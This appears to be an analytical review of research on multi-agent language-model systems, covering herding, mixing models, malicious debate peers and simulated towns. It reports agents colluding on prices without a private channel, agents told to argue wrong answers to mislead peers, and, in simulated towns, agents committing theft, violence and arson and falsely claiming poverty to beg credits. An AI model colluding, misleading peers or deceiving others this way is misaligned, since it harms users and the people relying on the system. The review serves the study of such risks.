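Copies of one model often make similar choices even when they have many options. Anthropic found that 18 of 30 agents picked the same branch name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When each agent in a swarm had to create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other.

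Shared habits do more harm when agents' choices affect each other. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, the agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their earnings. The agents that flooded the job queue had set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second, and in one run only about one request in 20,000 succeeded. Sellers with no private channel matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings, so similar agents may not need to talk to collude.

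Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be copies of Claude. Copies can also divide up work if they have a way to coordinate. In another test, 45 agents with identical instructions and a shared forum searched 15 software projects for security flaws. They specialised in different kinds of flaw and found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. The coordinating agents used about four times as much computation and could search more widely. In the areas that both groups searched, they were about equally efficient, but the two groups found only 12 of the same flaws.

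Giving each copy of a model a different personality may not be enough to prevent herding. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports herding in populations whose agents all shared one model but had different backgrounds and musical tastes.

Larger groups of copies can also be more predictable than small ones. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated the naming game with pairs of words in groups of different sizes. Individual GPT-4o agents had almost no preference between "White" and "African", yet "African" won in 60% of groups of three, 72% of groups of ten, 98% of groups of 100 and practically all groups of 1,000. A few chance early conversations can establish either word in a small group, but these chance effects average out in a large one, so the result depends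 on how the model responds to the words in its memory.

Interaction can even reverse a preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Models whose individual agents had nearly identical tendencies also diverged in groups. Groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents settled on "his", while groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her".

In Flint and colleagues' study, the group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000. A company that runs many large groups on one model may therefore get the same outcome from all of them, and tests on one agent or a small group may not predict it. The study did not test groups that mixed models, so its results don't show whether mixing would make outcomes less predictable or only replace one model's tendencies with another's.

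### Adding a different model to a debate

In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) had groups of three agents answer a mathematics question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Two agents always ran on the same model. The third was either another copy of that model, a different model that was honest, meaning that it tried to answer correctly, or that same different model with instructions to argue for a wrong answer.

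The table shows how often the original agents' final answers were correct, excluding the different model's answers. That model was OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b in the first two rows and Google's small Gemma 2B in the third.

| Original agents and questions | Third agent is a copy | Third agent is different and honest | Third agent is different and malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard questions | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% |
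| GPT-4.1, hard questions | 74.8% | 81.4% | 74.5% |
| Llama 1B, grade-school questions | 40.1% | 43.7% | 33.2% |

Compared with adding another copy of the same model, adding an honest newcomer raised the larger Llama model's accuracy by 29 points, and adding a malicious one lowered it by 20. A group that relies on an honest newcomer would therefore lose 49 points if someone compromised that newcomer. The GPT-4.1 agents were about as accurate with a malicious newcomer as with another copy, so nearly all of their corresponding loss came from losing the honest newcomer's help.

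The honest newcomer probably helped more through ability than through variety. The larger Llama agents started at 44% and reached 70% after reading gpt-oss-120b's answers once, whereas GPT-4.1, which started at 76%, could gain much less from them. The researchers did not test a newcomer that was different from the existing agents but no more capable, or one that was more capable but closely related to them.

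They also calculate how likely a newcomer must be to turn out malicious before adding it does more harm than good. If an honest newcomer brings a gain and a malicious one a loss, the break-even probability is

gain/(gain + loss).

Nilayam and colleagues get 98%, 88% and 77% for the three rows, which would make almost any newcomer worth adding. But they measure harm by the share of changed answers that end up wrong. For the larger Llama model, that share was 89% with a copy and 90% with a malicious newcomer, so the malicious newcomer seems almost harmless. It also made the Llama agents change their answers more than three times as often, which this measure doesn't count. Applying the formula to final accuracy instead gives 59%, 96% and 34%. For the smallest model, a newcomer with a 40% chance of being malicious would therefore do more harm than good.

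A further experiment began with two honest copies of a model and a malicious one, then replaced one of the honest copies with gpt-oss-120b. Among questions that every honest agent had right at first, the share on which at least one later gave a wrong answer fell from 31% to 6% with Llama and from 9% to 5% with GPT-4.1. The researchers conclude that variety can defend a group that an attacker has already entered. However, the honest agents in the lower figures include gpt-oss-120b, and replacing a weak agent with a strong one lowers the share even if the remaining copy is just as easy to mislead.

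### How many bad members does it take?

A company that runs ten different models instead of ten copies of one depends on ten developers rather than one. Suppose each model has an independent 5% chance of being dangerous, because of a hidden flaw or tampering. If the single model is dangerous, all ten copies are. The following table shows the risk that a group contains enough dangerous members to fail.

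| Dangerous members needed for failure | Ten copies | Ten different models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 2 | 5% | 9% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 5% | 0.1% |

Variety helps a group that can tolerate a few bad members and harms one that can't. A group of ten that uses a Byzantine agreement procedure can tolerate three bad members, so running different models instead of copies of one cuts the risk of exceeding that limit from 5% to 0.1%. But if every member knows a password that protects the whole system, a single bad member can leak it, and variety raises the risk from 5% to 40%.

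The same attack may work on several models, which would reduce the difference between the two columns. A varied group may also have to include models weaker than the best one.

### When agents read each other's solutions

A weak member does little harm if the group can check every answer and keep the best. *The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) tested three models on 11 optimisation problems that a program can score, where 0 is a trivial solution and 1 matches the best known. Each model was best at some problem. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.00 at packing circles into a square, while GPT-4o scored 0.52 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.75. Gemini was best at difference bases (sets of numbers whose differences cover a whole range), and GPT-4o was best at a problem from Paul Erdős about functions that overlap as little as possible with shifted copies of themselves.

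The researchers compared teams that worked independently and submitted the best result with teams that communicated in one of three ways. In a chain, each agent revised the previous agent's solution. In a review, one agent criticised a solution and another revised it. In a debate, two agents exchanged criticisms, then another merged their solutions. The table shows how much communication changed the score, so a negative number means that the independent teams did better. The averages also include two other problems on which every team scored zero.

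| Problem, mixed teams | Chain | Review | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing circles | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| Difference bases | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.14 |
| Flat polynomials | −0.03 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Shortest route | +0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Erdős's overlap problem | −0.08 | −0.28 | +0.14 |
| Designing a drug-like molecule | +0.01 | +0.09 | −0.04 |
| **Average, mixed teams** | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
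| **Average, same-model teams** | +0.05 | +0.04 | +0.01 |

Communication slightly helped teams whose agents all used the same model, but it hurt teams that mixed models. Ann and colleagues argue that reading a complete solution makes agents stay close to it, so a mixed team loses the differences that made it useful. They call this loss the interaction tax.

The averages depend on very few problems. Same-model teams gained from chains and reviews almost entirely because of Erdős's problem. Mixed teams lost the most when debating how to pack circles, but same-model teams lost nearly as much (0.52), so erased differences can't be the main cause. The difference bases problem fits the argument best, since debate raised same-model teams' score by 0.31 and lowered mixed teams' score by 0.14. Mixed teams also had less room to improve, because choosing the best of several different solutions had already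 given them a better starting point.

The direct evidence that solutions became more alike is also weak. The average distance between solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229 in a system where agents worked independently and another agent then merged their proposals, but in debates it was 0.312. Repeated attempts by a single model were also 0.312 apart, so by this measure the three models' solutions were hardly more varied than one model's.

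In a separate test on three problems, mixed teams scored 0.19 higher than same-model teams. Without Erdős's problem, the advantage was only 0.01. GPT-4o gave the same simple answer to that problem every time, and that answer scored 0.71. The mixed team benefited from including GPT-4o, but three copies of GPT-4o would presumably have done at least as well.

Criticism from a different model had opposite effects on two problems with strict rules. One was to fill a knapsack with valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. After debate, mixed teams produced a valid answer in all ten runs and same-model teams in two. The other was to find a large set of whole numbers up to 100 in which no three are evenly spaced. Mixed teams never produced a valid answer to this problem, while same-model teams did in six of ten runs. Ann and colleagues suggest that critics can easily spot an overweight knapsack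 but struggle to find three evenly spaced numbers. That explanation is doubtful, because when Gemini reviewed its own work, valid answers rose from 0% to 47% on the knapsack problem and from 0% to 73% on the number problem, where errors are supposedly harder to spot.

Other studies give better evidence that communication reduces variety. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) compares each group discussion with the same agents working alone, so it can subtract the agreement that would have occurred without discussion. Discussion reduced variety further by moving the groups toward more extreme positions rather than a compromise, and in 53 runs every agent that held a position ended on the same side. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that mixing models restored some variety of ideas in groups where members deferred to a leader. Mixed-model groups of equals also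 produced more varied ideas than any single-model group, though more varied ideas are not necessarily better.

### Sharing a scarce resource

Agents that compete for limited capacity need to avoid all acting at once. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) reports that variety among them helps only when capacity is plentiful. Seven agents repeatedly chose whether to use a resource that could serve between one and six of them. Each ran on a very small, old language model (124 to 410 million parameters) that predicted the next round's demand from a list of recent figures. In the more sophisticated populations, the models differed and each agent adjusted how far it followed its model's prediction. In some of these populations, agents also formed groups with others that behaved similarly.

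These populations overloaded the resource more often than the simplest one when capacity was less than about half the number of agents, but almost never overloaded it when capacity was more than about 60% of that number. With room for only one agent, the population that formed groups overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds. Johnson concludes that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations should run identical cheap software, while seven cars sharing five stations should run different models that learn.

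But the simplest population contained no language models. Johnson calculated its results by assuming each agent uses the resource with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents. That rule requires knowing the capacity, which the other populations were never told. The table compares this population with seven agents that ignore capacity and flip a fair coin.

| Capacity for seven agents | Overload if agents match capacity on average | Overload if agents flip a fair coin |
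|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The fair coins do worse below half capacity and better above it, as the sophisticated populations did, even though the coins are identical and do not learn. The crossover may therefore have little to do with variety. When capacity was plentiful, the agents that formed groups still sent an average of only three or four members to the resource, so they avoided overload partly by leaving capacity unused.

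A fairer test of variety would compare identical learning agents with varied learning agents. When the resource was scarce, the identical learners overloaded it more than any other population, because all seven could move together. Variety therefore seems to have helped learning agents even under scarcity, although the result for identical learners also comes from a calculation.

Larger models had similar trouble. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran groups of three or four agents on commercial models. The larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones did so in 53.8%, though other conditions also differed. Agents choosing at random with the right probability would have overloaded it in 26% to 31% of rounds. They attribute this to agents reasoning alike from the same history and so acting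 together. If so, adding randomness to each agent's decision could break up the pattern without adding new models, provided the agents know the capacity and the size of the group.

Using a variety of models may help even less when all agents receive the same misleading information. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes simulated financial markets in which language models responded to such information together. The market's errors were five to seven times as large as with random noise alone. The paper concludes that using more models from more providers would not remove the main cause.

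### Five simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) followed agents for much longer. Five simulated towns each had ten agents, who lived there for 15 days, had to earn credits to stay alive and could make laws by vote. The rules banned theft, violence and arson, but the software allowed all three. Four towns each ran on a single model. The fifth had two Claude, two GPT-5-mini, three Grok and three Gemini agents. Emergence AI's own report, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, gives the number of crimes in one representative run of each town.

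| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |

A town with both good and bad members would usually fall between the extremes even if variety had no effect. The mixed town's position there therefore does little to support Emergence AI's suggestion that variety may partly prevent runaway disorder. If every agent had behaved as it did among its own copies, the mixed town would have had five survivors and about 260 crimes. It had fewer survivors and more crimes, although the research paper counts only 237 violations, which would put crime below that estimate. Each town was run only once, so neither difference is strong evidence about variety.

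The company also reports that Claude agents, peaceful among themselves, took up intimidation and theft in the mixed town. This looks minor in the paper's figures, since one of the two Claude agents committed three violations and the other none, in more than 8,000 actions between them. Grok agents changed more, in the opposite direction, with violations falling from 4.6% of their actions among copies of themselves to 0.4% in the mixed town. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 91% of the mixed town's violations, while the third committed only three, so knowing an agent's model doesn't reliably predict how it will behave.

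Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. Seven of the agents had died, which is a simpler explanation than Akkil and colleagues' suggestion that the agents may have developed some restraint.

Claude's town had the least crime, but it also had the most confirmed cases of agents begging for credits while falsely claiming to have none, with 18. Its agents all survived to the end, so they had more time to lie than agents in the towns that died out, but Gemini's agents also survived and had only three such cases. A developer choosing members for a mixed group could therefore pick different models depending on whether they define honesty as obeying the rules or telling the truth.

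### Separating variety from quality

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) separates the effects of variety and quality in systems that combine six answers into one. For each mixture, the researchers measured the average accuracy of the models supplying the answers and how much the answers differed, then estimated how each affected the final result. Variety and accuracy each improved the result when the other was held constant. But seeking variety often meant including weaker models, and taking all six answers from the best model usually worked better than mixing models.

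Such estimates can still be misleading if varied mixtures differ in some other way. An experiment could separate the effects more directly by starting with a group of copies and replacing one member with each of the following in turn:

- a different model with the same accuracy, to measure the effect of variety
- a more accurate model that makes similar mistakes, to measure the effect of quality
- a model that is both different and more accurate, to see whether the two effects add up.

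Every group would need the same number of members, computing budget and communication rules. Running the agents alone as well would show how much of any change came from their interaction. Repeating the test with the new member told to mislead the others would measure the risk of adding that member, separately from the benefit.
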